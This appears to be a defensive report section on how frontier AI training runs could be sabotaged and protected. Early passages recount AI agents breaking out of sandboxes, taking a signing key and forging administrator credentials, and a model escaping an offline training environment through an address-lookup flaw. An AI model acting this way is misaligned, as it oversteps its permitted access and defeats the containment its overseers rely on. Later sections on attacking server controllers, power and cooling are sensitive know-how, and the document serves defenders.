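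The incident was unlike a state attack in two ways. The agents began inside the network with permission to run code, which an outside attacker would first have to gain. They also set off alerts and crashed a server, which a careful intruder would avoid. They still remained active for a long time, which is worrying because an employee, or a malicious package running in a sandbox, could start from much the same position and set off fewer alerts. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

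### Pauses, offline training and a central halt

OpenAI lost far more training time to its precautions than to the crash of the package service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company attributed the pause to the incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered.

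OpenAI then gave its models a stored copy of the web to use during training. On 20 September, a model found a way out of this offline environment through an error in the system that looks up internet addresses. The company paused frontier training and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). During the pause, it had its models search for weaknesses. They found ways to break out of virtual machines and to pass messages through the hardware, but no route to the internet that they could easily use undetected.

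By November, OpenAI had made offline training its standard practice for frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines, within a cluster that has no internet connection. The company says the July incident showed why sandboxes alone are not enough. TechCentral.ie notes in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

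Disconnecting the training cluster from the internet makes it harder for an intruder to send commands or copy weights out. It is less useful against sabotage that needs no further commands. A malicious software package that passed inspection could still sabotage the run from inside the offline cluster, and so could someone who works there.

OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitoring system orders the job to stop, Control Room refuses its later requests. The delay occurs because OpenAI stores approvals temporarily to handle the number of requests, a practice it hopes to end.

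This could quickly stop a reinforcement learning run that someone had tampered with, but only after a person or a monitor detected the tampering. It would do little for pretraining, which doesn't depend on the model producing output for a task. Control Room is also an obvious target, because the system refuses all requests if it fails. That is sensible protection against a rogue model, but an attacker who disabled Control Room could halt much of OpenAI's research. The company says it designed the service to keep working when other systems fail.

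### What intrusion costs with AI

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported how cheaply a model can now take over a protected network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in, and told each model to gain administrative control of the research section. It gave the models no login details or further instructions.

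Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI turned off their safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network, although its machines had automated protection. A common Windows defence for login details was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof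 that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

The $168 therefore covers only one stage of an attack and leaves out getting inside, remaining unnoticed and learning enough about a training run to damage it. A state could easily afford much more, but it may lack enough skilled people to study several targets for months. A model that does expert work unattended for 15 hours could make up for some of that shortage. The developer can use the same models to look for flaws first, as OpenAI did during its September pause.

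### Signed checkpoints and approval by two people

Smith and Ingram advise organisations to verify the digital signatures of models they download. A developer can protect its own checkpoints in the same way. When the training software saves a checkpoint, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Before a restart, it calculates the hash again and loads the file only if the signature matches.

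A signature lets a developer detect edits to a stored checkpoint, but not corruption of the weights before the software saves them, because the damaged checkpoint will receive a valid signature. Signing also fails if the attacker has the key. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator credentials, and six days later agents from a different model found it among leftover files and made new credentials. A developer should therefore keep its checkpoint key in separate hardware that can sign a file without revealing the key.

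Limiting access reduces the number of people and programs that can do harm. OpenAI says it has removed vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges, which an account holds all the time instead of only for a particular task. If each job has its own short-lived credential, a thief who steals one gets access to less, and investigators can more easily tell from the logs which job it came from.

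Requiring a second person to approve every change to a run makes sabotage harder for a lone insider or someone with one stolen account. But changes can be frequent. On ByteDance's training platform, engineers interrupted jobs to change code or data more than 100 times a day on average. Reviewing each change carefully would take a lot of time, and hurried reviewers might approve a harmful setting that looked like ordinary tuning. A developer could apply the rule only to its largest runs. Wherever the rule applies, the cluster has to block unapproved code automatically, or anyone with direct access to the machines could ignore the rule.

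### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, define five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop standard operations by leading state hacking organisations, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable ones.

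Outsiders can't easily tell how secure the leading companies are, because a detailed account of a company's defences would also help attackers. The July incident offers unusually direct evidence about OpenAI. Agents that started in restricted sandboxes became administrators of a research cluster, and an insider with similar skills might have done the same. This suggests that at least part of the company's research environment fell short of level 3 at the time. OpenAI may have protected its most valuable weights better than its test machines, and it has since rebuilt much of the environment. But a state that made a frontier run a top priority would be a level 5 attacker, far more dangerous than those level 3 is meant to stop.

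RAND's levels may also need revision as AI gets better at hacking. RAND describes a level 3 attacker as about ten people with several months and up to $1 million. If a small group can use AI to do work that once needed a hundred specialists, defences built for level 3 may no longer stop that group.

The scale measures protection against theft, which only partly overlaps with protection against sabotage. Strict access control helps against both. Limiting how much data can leave a cluster slows the theft of weights that fill terabytes of storage, but it hardly affects a saboteur, who may need to change only a few lines of code.

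## Attacks through chips, power and cooling

A training run also depends on its servers and the building around them, and most of that equipment now has software and a network connection. Small computers inside the servers control their power and settings, and other controllers run the network switches, backup batteries, pumps and chillers. An attacker who broke into these could delay or stop a run without touching its code, data or weights. Researchers have broken into many such controllers, but there appears to be no public case of anyone using one to stop or slow a frontier training run.

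### How one part can stop a whole run

A synchronous run stops when one replica drops out of the gradient exchange. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a way to keep very large runs going despite failures, notes that a single failed server usually disables a whole replica.

Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes that if one part fails on average once every *m* hours, a job that needs *N* such parts will fail about once every *m*/*N* hours. According to Lockwood, Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or one every 186 minutes. Across its 16,384 GPUs, that is one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. A job on 100,000 equally reliable GPUs would stop about every half hour.

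An attacker needs to reach only one machine to stop a synchronous run. But developers expect machine failures and restart automatically, so a single stop delays the run by minutes. To cause a serious delay, the attacker would have to break something that takes a long time to repair, or cause failures repeatedly.

### Chip firmware and server controllers

Most data-centre servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, check its temperature and update its firmware (the low-level software built into hardware). The BMC works even when the server is switched off, and ordinary security software cannot monitor what it does.

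NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's researchers found in widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). The team wrote nine working exploits. Starting from the controller, it gained access to the server's main operating system and turned off the check that stops a server from starting up with untrusted software. An intruder with this access could presumably also switch the server off in the middle of a training run. AMI has since patched the flaws.

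Attackers have exploited at least one BMC flaw outside the laboratory. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes another AMI flaw, which lets an outsider skip the login. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, warns that an attacker could trap thousands of servers in endless restarts or ruin hardware with excessive voltage, but it gives no example of either happening. It also suggests that hostile states will target AI training, but it infers this from how much a run costs.

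GPUs also have firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the NVIDIA feature that protects data on a GPU from whoever controls the server, assumes that an attacker who controls the server or its BMC could replace the GPU's firmware or disconnect the GPU. Altered firmware might make a chip slower or less accurate without crashing it. Signature checks make the firmware harder to replace. The study lists firmware replacement as a threat but did not carry it out.

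Researchers have, however, made GPUs crash repeatedly. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that a hostile program on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, caused about one uncorrectable memory error an hour. Each error stopped everything running on the GPU. Based on typical repair times, *GPUThor* estimates that this would make a cloud server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. After the ninth error, within 18 hours, the card's status report marked it as eligible for replacement, so an engineer might well have concluded that the card was defective.

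The tested GPUs lack a feature that confines such an error to the program it affects, so the same attack might do less harm on GPUs that have it. The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU. A customer of a shared cloud service can do this easily, but a frontier developer does not rent out its GPUs during a training run, so the attacker would already need access to the developer's systems.

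### The network

Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings. Salpekar and colleagues explain that one layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects racks into zones, and a third connects zones and buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. The links between zones and buildings have only about a third of the capacity the machines could use, so losing some of these links could slow the exchange of gradients.

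Administrators configure the network switches through software. An intruder with the same access could disconnect a rack, which would stop a synchronous run, or drop a small share of messages, which would slow every exchange. Both effects are inferences from how training works, since nobody appears to have demonstrated an attack on a run through its network.

Spare cables and switches offer some protection, but the network's software controls when traffic moves to them. The network has nothing like a fuse, which works whatever the software does. A short network fault can also stop training for much longer than the fault itself lasts, because the GPUs may have to reconnect from the beginning. At Meta, reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

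### The power supply

The largest training sites use as much electricity as a city. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, gives figures for 11 sites based on Epoch AI's data from early 2026.

| Site | Direct power (MW) | Estimated cooling water (litres per hour) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic–Amazon Project Rainier, Indiana | 751 | 458,000 |
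| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 614 | 375,000 |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | 543 | 331,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 506 | 309,000 |
| xAI Colossus 1, Tennessee | 498 | 304,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 474 | 289,000 |
| Amazon Canton, Mississippi | 341 | 208,000 |
| OpenAI–Oracle Stargate, Texas | 295 | 180,000 |
| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | 279 | 170,000 |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | 195 | 119,000 |
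| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 189 | 115,000 |

The study adds 14% to the direct power to cover cooling and electrical losses, which brings Project Rainier to 856 MW. The water figures are much rougher because Clancy and Naugle multiplied each site's power by the same average, 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour, regardless of how the site cools its chips. Neither the study nor Help Net Security's June 2026 report on it, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, includes a unit of time for the water, but the calculation gives litres per hour.

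*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how electricity reaches the chips. It passes from the grid to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which covers short outages, and then through power distribution units to the cabinets. Large data centres usually have two independent such paths, so the computers can keep running if one fails.

Staff often monitor this equipment through network cards, which give attackers a way in. CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY*, an advisory from May 2025, warns that flaws in two such products could let a remote attacker run code on them or disable them. CISA knew of no public exploitation at the time. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers*, researchers at the security company Claroty found that the two flaws together gave access to the UPS itself. iTnews' *CISA issues warning about data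 centre PDUs* reports similar flaws found earlier in Dataprobe's power distribution units, which can switch individual outlets on and off remotely.

Switching off one cabinet would stop a synchronous run until other machines took over. Switching off one UPS should do less, because the second power path can carry the load. But engineers designed this duplication for accidents, which rarely disable both paths at once. If the UPSs on both paths use the same model of network card, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other.

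Ji and colleagues studied how the computers themselves can disturb the power supply. A GPU's power use jumps when it starts calculating and drops when it waits, and in a training run thousands of GPUs do this together. Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have worked on ways to smooth these swings. A malicious cloud customer could deliberately make the swings worse.

The team tested parts of this idea on real GPUs and on inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, but its most alarming results come from simulation. With 1,000 GPUs on a 1 MW local system that got 90% of its power from solar panels and similar sources, the current became badly distorted and the system unstable. This calculation assumed that all the GPUs changed their power use at exactly the same time. Widespread blackouts occurred only in extreme simulated cases. The results may not carry over to a site that uses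 hundreds of megawatts and has a strong grid connection, where the attacker would also have to control what thousands of GPUs were doing.

Fuses and simple circuit breakers cut off dangerous currents without software. They protect the equipment by disconnecting it, so the run would still stop, but it could resume once staff had made the supply safe. Replacing burnt-out equipment would take far longer. Some modern breakers have limits that staff can change over a network, so those breakers give less protection against an intruder.

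### Liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), so 100,000 of them would produce up to 120 MW. Fans can still cool many servers, but NVIDIA's densely packed NVL72 racks need liquid piped directly to the chips.

*Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) describes how data centers are usually cooled and powered. Coolant distribution units pump liquid through the servers, and a chiller plant supplies the cold water that carries the heat away. The cooling equipment gets its electricity from the same UPS and power distribution units as the servers, so a power failure can also cause a cooling failure.

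Claroty's researchers also examined Trane's Tracer SC+, a controller that manages heating and cooling in many buildings, including data centres. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28252*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, states that an attacker could bypass the login and take full control of the device. NIST's *CVE-2026-28255* (2026) records another flaw in the same products, a password built into the software, and dates it to 12 March. Trane and Vertiv worked with Claroty to patch their products. An older CISA advisory, which WaterISAC summarises, warned that flaws in Rittal chillers could let an attacker turn off cooling or change the target temperature.

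The flaws are well established, but their effect on a training run is inferred, and none of this research measured how large it would be. Chips that get too hot slow down and then switch off. In a synchronous run, every chip waits for the slowest, so a single overheated rack could slow the whole run. A slightly higher coolant temperature might cause this without setting off an alarm.

In Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), US Army Reserve officer Scott Pleasants argues that false temperature or usage readings could lead a job scheduler to pile work onto machines that are already hot. He bases this on an analogy with Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group that used the control systems of Ukraine's power grid to attack it, and offers no experiment. His argument applies better to a shared cloud than to a large pretraining run, which keeps all its GPUs busy and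 so leaves the scheduler little room to concentrate the work.

Built-in circuits can shut down an overheating chip even if the building's controllers report a normal temperature. Relief valves open under pressure without a computer, and staff may be able to run pumps by hand. As with power, these safeguards make the chips much more likely to survive, but they will not keep the run going.

### How much time extra failures would cost

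If the hardware survives, the delay depends on how often the run stops and how much time each stop wastes. Engineers have a standard way to estimate the delay. Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *M* the average time between failures, *R* the time it takes to restart, and *T* the time between checkpoints.

Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A failure can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, *T*/2, and then the restart takes *R*. With one failure every *M* minutes, the total share of time lost is

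*C*/*T* + (*T*/2 + *R*)/*M*

Saving more often makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The best compromise is *T* = √(2*CM*), and the loss is then

√(2*C*/*M*) + *R*/*M*

*Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) derives this result, which builds on an older approximation by Young. The team behind Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, weighed the same trade-off in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) and saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. That would be the best interval if, for example, a save took one minute and a failure came every 19 hours.

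For Llama 3, the mean time between failures (*M*) was 186 minutes. If saving took 1 minute and restarting took 10, the best interval between saves would be about 19 minutes. The run would lose 10.4% of its time to saving and repeated work and 5.4% to restarts, or about 16% in all. If an attacker doubled the failure rate, *M* would fall to 93 minutes and the loss would rise to about 25%. On these assumptions, the 54-day run contained about 45.5 days of useful work, which would take about 61 days at the higher failure rate.

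To gain a week, the attacker would have to cause nearly eight extra failures a day for two months, or about 470 in total. Engineers would surely notice that their cluster had become half as reliable, even if they did not suspect sabotage.

Faster recovery makes the attack less effective. The table shows the same run with three restart times.

| Restart time | Time lost normally | Time lost with twice the failures | Normal length of run | Length with twice the failures |
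|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 16% | 25% | 54 days | 61 days |
| 3 minutes | 12% | 18% | 52 days | 55 days |
| 1 minute | 11% | 16% | 51 days | 54 days |

A developer that cut its restart time from ten minutes to one could suffer twice as many failures and still finish in 54 days.

The assumed times are probably too long. Lockwood notes that Llama 3 spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, compared with 84% in the example. He also cites Google's report that faster recovery helped raise this share from 85% to 97% for its largest Gemini job.

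The formula assumes that failures come at random. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of pretraining on 504 GPUs, reports an average loss of 0.98 hours across 23 abnormal stops, close to half of the 2.2-hour interval between saves that the team used in one stage. Some stops lost only a few minutes, and others two to three hours. An attacker might time failures to increase the loss. If every extra failure in the Llama 3 example came just before a save, the loss would be about 31% instead of 25%, unless the developer changed its save schedule.

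The formula also assumes that saving and restarting take little time compared with the gap between failures, which is not true of the largest clusters. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes and needs 10 minutes to recover from each one. With a one-minute save, the formula would give a loss of 89%. That figure is unreliable, but it does show why a developer can't simply run a job of that size in the old way and save more often.

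### Stopping a run or slowing it

Stopping a training run is certain to delay it, but the developer notices immediately and starts repairs. An attacker can slow a run for longer, though each day of slowing causes less delay. If every step took 5% longer, a run planned for 54 days would finish less than three days late. To delay it by a week, the attacker would have to make steps about 13% longer for the whole run.

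Developers have good tools for finding a single slow machine. Meta's software collects timing data from all the GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and looks for those that delay the others. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 faults, and it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. These faults made jobs hang, so the test does not show how well the software finds small slowdowns. It would also have trouble detecting an attack that slowed every GPU equally, such as a small rise in coolant temperature across a whole site, because no machine would stand out.

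Undetected damage to the model can waste much more time than slowing the run. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) adds a detection delay to the checkpoint calculation. If an error goes unnoticed for a time *d*, the run loses *T*/2 + *d* + *R*, because it has to return to a checkpoint from before the error. With a delay of one day, seven errors would set the Llama 3 example back by a week, about as much as 470 crashes. Finding errors sooner would reduce this loss, while saving checkpoints more often would hardly help. However, the attacker could not be sure that an error was large enough to matter, or that engineers would take a day to find it.

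Spare machines help against both attacks that stop a training run and attacks that slow it. When a GPU failed at Meta, finding a replacement in its private cloud could take up to five minutes. Keeping spares on standby made this much faster. Engineers can also replace a slow server before investigating it, but this fails if the replacement has the same compromised firmware.

Fault-tolerant training, in which the other replicas continue while one restarts, makes crashes much less useful to an attacker. In Meta's system, the returning replica copies a recent checkpoint from other GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero in its first step, after which it has the same weights as the rest. On 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause from 10 minutes to 3. Meta found no significant loss of quality in the finished model, but tested this with only 256 GPUs. SPARe gives groups of GPUs some overlapping work,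 so a step can finish without all of them. In simulations of a cluster with 600,000 GPUs, it shortened training by 40–50% compared with older methods.

Developers still have little basis for choosing between such methods. *FailBench* (2026), which describes itself as the first direct comparison on the same machines, covers seven ways of dividing up training and eight ways of surviving crashes. It tests only crashes, so it can't show which methods work best when machines run slowly or produce wrong results.

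Spreading a run over several buildings limits the harm from a power or cooling attack. Meta keeps each replica of the model within one building, so an outage in one building need not stop the replicas in others. If a run used four equal buildings and one went down for a week, the run could continue at about three-quarters of its normal speed and would lose less than two days of progress. Engineers can also compare the buildings' speeds, which makes it easier to spot an attack that quietly slows one of them.

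This protection is weaker if the buildings have much in common. Meta's buildings are close together, so they may depend on the same part of the electricity grid. If buildings share the same BMC firmware and management network, one intruder could disable them all. A developer could use different suppliers and separate networks, but its staff would have more kinds of equipment to maintain and patch.

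## Why the cause of a failed or weak run is hard to find

Sabotage delays a developer most when engineers cannot tell what went wrong, because they may repair the wrong thing or repeat the fault in the next run. The run may crash, the loss may behave strangely, or the finished model may be weaker than its developer expected, and all of these also happen without an attacker. Engineers usually have an error message and a machine to test after a crash, but they may have only a low score to work from when a model is disappointing.

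### Crashes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the best-known count of ordinary failures. Over 54 days of pretraining, the job stopped 466 times, with 47 planned stops and 419 unexpected ones. Salpekar and colleagues give a similar count for a later Meta job on about twice as many GPUs.

| Recorded cause | Llama 3 (16,384 GPUs) | Later job (about 32,000 GPUs) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
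| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |
| Software bug | 54 | 48 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 36 |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 42 |
| Communication timeout | 7 | 61 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37 (with other numerical errors) |
| PCIe device (parts attached to a server's main board) | not listed | 122 |
| Everything else | 65 | 127 |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

Some of the percentages in Meta's Llama 3 paper do not match its counts. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 stops, which is 35%, but the paper gives 30.1%.

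A communication timeout shows only that some chips waited too long for others. In the later job, 61 stops were timeouts and Meta labelled another seven "unknown", so the published breakdown gives no underlying cause for about one stop in ten.

Engineers usually begin by checking whether a fault stays with one server after a restart, in which case they suspect hardware, or returns on different servers, in which case they suspect software. The symptom alone rarely identifies the cause. Wan and colleagues list a month of incidents in ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from engineers' own code and 21 from infrastructure, such as broken memory. Of 26 jobs that hung, five hung because of the code and 21 because of the infrastructure. New code makes the cause harder to find, because a failure just after an update could come from either the update or a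 newly assigned machine. Meta (2025) warns that complicated networks can also lead engineers to blame the wrong part.

Engineers who correctly trace a failed or weak run to a piece of code or a GPU may still not discover sabotage, because malicious code looks like a bug and a GPU with altered firmware looks like a worn-out one.

Developers also have good reason not to look for the exact cause. Thousands of GPUs sit idle while engineers investigate, so ByteDance's system removes suspect machines quickly and diagnoses them later. In one case, it removed six machines from a stalled job, and several days of background testing then showed that two had defective GPU cores. Across 19 large jobs, retrying resolved 22.7% of failures. During the Llama 3 run, only three interruptions needed significant manual work. If an attacker caused a fault that disappeared on restart, developers would probably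 not investigate it.

Runs can also slow down without an attack. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because GPUs reduced their speed in the midday heat. At ByteDance, a diagnostic tool accidentally removed a setting that held the GPUs' speed constant, and the job ran slowly until engineers traced the problem to the tool.

### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. *K2-Horizon* counts one whenever the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. By that measure, the flagship had 376 spikes during pretraining, and 222 of them were in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

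The number of spikes varies greatly even between models from the same team. The K2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights were trained on the same batches in the same order. The smaller one had 509 spikes and 43 rollbacks of more than 250 steps, and the larger one had 105 spikes and 13 rollbacks. The data alone cannot explain this difference. Because the number varies so much, a developer has no standard rate of spikes to compare with that of a run that may have been sabotaged.

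The timing of spikes also does little to reveal their cause. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the team's previous model, in which the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In most of the newer runs, only 43–67% came that early, probably because of an ordinary change of method in which the team kept the learning rate at its peak instead of gradually lowering it. The size of the gradient gave almost no warning, since it was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike.

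Many things can cause a spike. *COPUS* (2026) traces some spikes to increases in batch size, which leave the optimiser's running averages out of date for a few steps and make the updates too large. The paper also reports that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 spikes. Each time, its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that seemed to have triggered the spike.

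Skipping the batches that trigger a loss spike can hide a deeper problem. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that skipping them only postponed the next spike. They also studied "time-bomb spikes", in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then gets steadily worse without recovering. In one test, two models with 404 million weights had almost the same loss for most of the run, until the one with the higher learning rate failed.

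The failure came from rounding. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the prediction. Over a long run, all the scores can drift towards very large values together. At that size, 16-bit numbers are too imprecise to record small differences between the scores. Using 32-bit numbers for only the last layer prevented the failure in the team's tests.

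These were small models, and the team raised their learning rates to provoke trouble, so a well-protected frontier run may never fail this way. Still, when a run collapses after weeks of good progress, the cause may be a setting that engineers chose before the run began, and an investigator who searches only the logs from the day of the collapse could miss it.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) shows how a team can narrow down the cause. During training, the loss of its chemistry models jumped and did not recover. The team saw the same behaviour on several supercomputers with different GPUs, which ruled out a defective machine. The problem persisted when they changed how they split the data into tokens, and they could not trace it to any particular example. Changing the model's design and one optimiser setting fixed it. This approach works well when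 a developer can repeat the failure many times, which is much harder for a frontier run.

Most spikes are not worth so much effort. *BioMatrix* (2026) tested copies of its biology model saved before and after each large spike and found no meaningful damage. Developers are therefore usually right to ignore brief spikes, but this habit also makes an attack somewhat easier to miss.

### Silent data corruption

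Faulty hardware sometimes returns a wrong result without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Silent data corruption is the natural fault most like subtle sabotage, so its effects give some idea of what an attacker could achieve with small errors and whether anyone would notice.

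*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 15 defective servers that had failed a cloud provider's checks, each paired with a healthy one. The test software fixed the order of every calculation, so healthy servers always produced identical results and any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

On the worst server, an average of about 2.9% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong, while some other servers made no errors in that test. Single values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's size.

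The team then trained models from scratch on each server. The loss was nearly identical to that on a healthy server, but the weights drifted further and further from the healthy model's. They drifted at similar rates on most servers, regardless of how often those servers made errors. The team concluded that a small error only starts the divergence, and that training itself then increases it.

Fine-tuning an existing model on question-answering tasks usually worked on the faulty servers too. The models from most faulty servers were about as accurate as the healthy model, and they disagreed with it no more often than a second healthy model trained on the data in a different order. In the one exception, a faulty server caused a spike near the end of training, and its model scored zero on a reading test where the healthy model scored 90.8%.

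Follow-up tests on 12 faulty servers showed that the damage depends on how stable the training already is. With cautious settings, the worst final loss was 0.17% higher than on a healthy server. With a learning rate ten times higher, five servers did clearly worse, and on one of these the training broke down. When training used the same high rate but started from a healthy checkpoint saved after the unstable early phase, the worst increase was 0.05%. Investigators who find a defective server in an unstable run therefore can't assume that it caused the instability, because it may have made an existing weakness worse.

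All these experiments ran each model on a single server for a few thousand steps. A frontier run averages the gradients from one bad server with those from many good ones, but it also lasts much longer.

Errors that look like natural corruption are hard to notice, but they usually do little harm. To weaken a model reliably, an attacker would need errors that are larger, more widespread or consistently in a harmful direction, and those should be easier to recognise. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) could help with recognising them because it describes the patterns that real defects produce, based on more than three million simulator hours of tests on faulty GPU circuits. For example, most of the bit errors in the simulations changed several bits of a number at once. An error pattern that hardware rarely produces would deserve a closer look, though a careful attacker could study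 the same patterns.

### Why identical runs give different results

Large training jobs normally give slightly different answers each time, so it is difficult to check for tampering by repeating the calculation and seeing whether the answer changes.

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In a training run, thousands of GPUs exchange gradients at slightly different times, and the software may add the gradients in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but training can make them grow, as Ma and colleagues found with differences caused by hardware errors.

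A developer can measure this ordinary variation by repeating the same training. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes doing this without any faults and recording the largest gap in loss between any two runs. The researchers then compared the effect of deliberately introduced errors with that gap. Repeating the training of a frontier model would mean paying for several full runs, so developers can do it only on short stretches of training or on small models.

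Developers can also force the software to use a fixed order of operations. Salpekar and colleagues did this on single servers by switching off some speed improvements and the automatic selection of the fastest algorithm. At ByteDance, engineers who change the code sometimes go back several steps and check that the loss matches the earlier record to the last bit. Large jobs can therefore be repeated exactly if the developer plans for it.

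Some protections against crashes make the cause harder to find. In Meta's fault-tolerant system, replicas drop out and return while the others continue, so the amount of data in each step varies. An exact replay would need a record of which replicas took part in each step.

### When the finished model disappoints

Developers judge whether a model is disappointing by comparing it with what they expected, and the expectation may be wrong. To form that expectation, they train a series of small models, measure how the loss falls as they add weights and data, and extend the trend to the large run. *K2-Horizon* gives some support for this method. It divided each model's loss during training by its final loss, and the curves for four models with between 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights almost coincided. A run whose curve had a different shape would attract attention, but developers can't make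 this comparison until the run ends because it requires the final loss.

Small errors in forecasting a run's loss can hide a lot of damage. In the formula that Subramanyam and colleagues fitted, corrupting half the samples raised the loss by only 1.4%, although undoing the harm would take about twice as much data. A developer whose forecast could be off by 2% would have no reason to find that increase suspicious.

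Forecasts also stop applying when developers change the training plan. The K2 flagship's average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of its first phase to 1.10 at the start of the second because the team had switched to a different mixture of data, so the two figures are not comparable. Meta changed its data several times while training Llama 3, partly because it found that some of the text was low quality.

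A weak model can therefore result from poor data, a design that worked only at small scale, a mistake in post-training, a faulty test or an optimistic forecast. The timing of the decline helps engineers tell these causes apart. If scores fell sharply between two checkpoints, they can look for an event in that interval. If the model was slightly worse than expected from the beginning, they have no period of normal performance to compare it with. A second set of tests, run by separate staff with separate software, would show whether the scores are wrong.

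### Rewind, replay, compare and bisect

Engineers usually start diagnosing a problem by returning to a checkpoint from before it appeared and rerunning the same steps with the same data. If the problem disappears, the likely cause is a temporary hardware fault. If it comes back at the same place, they suspect the data, the code, the settings or the weights in the checkpoint.

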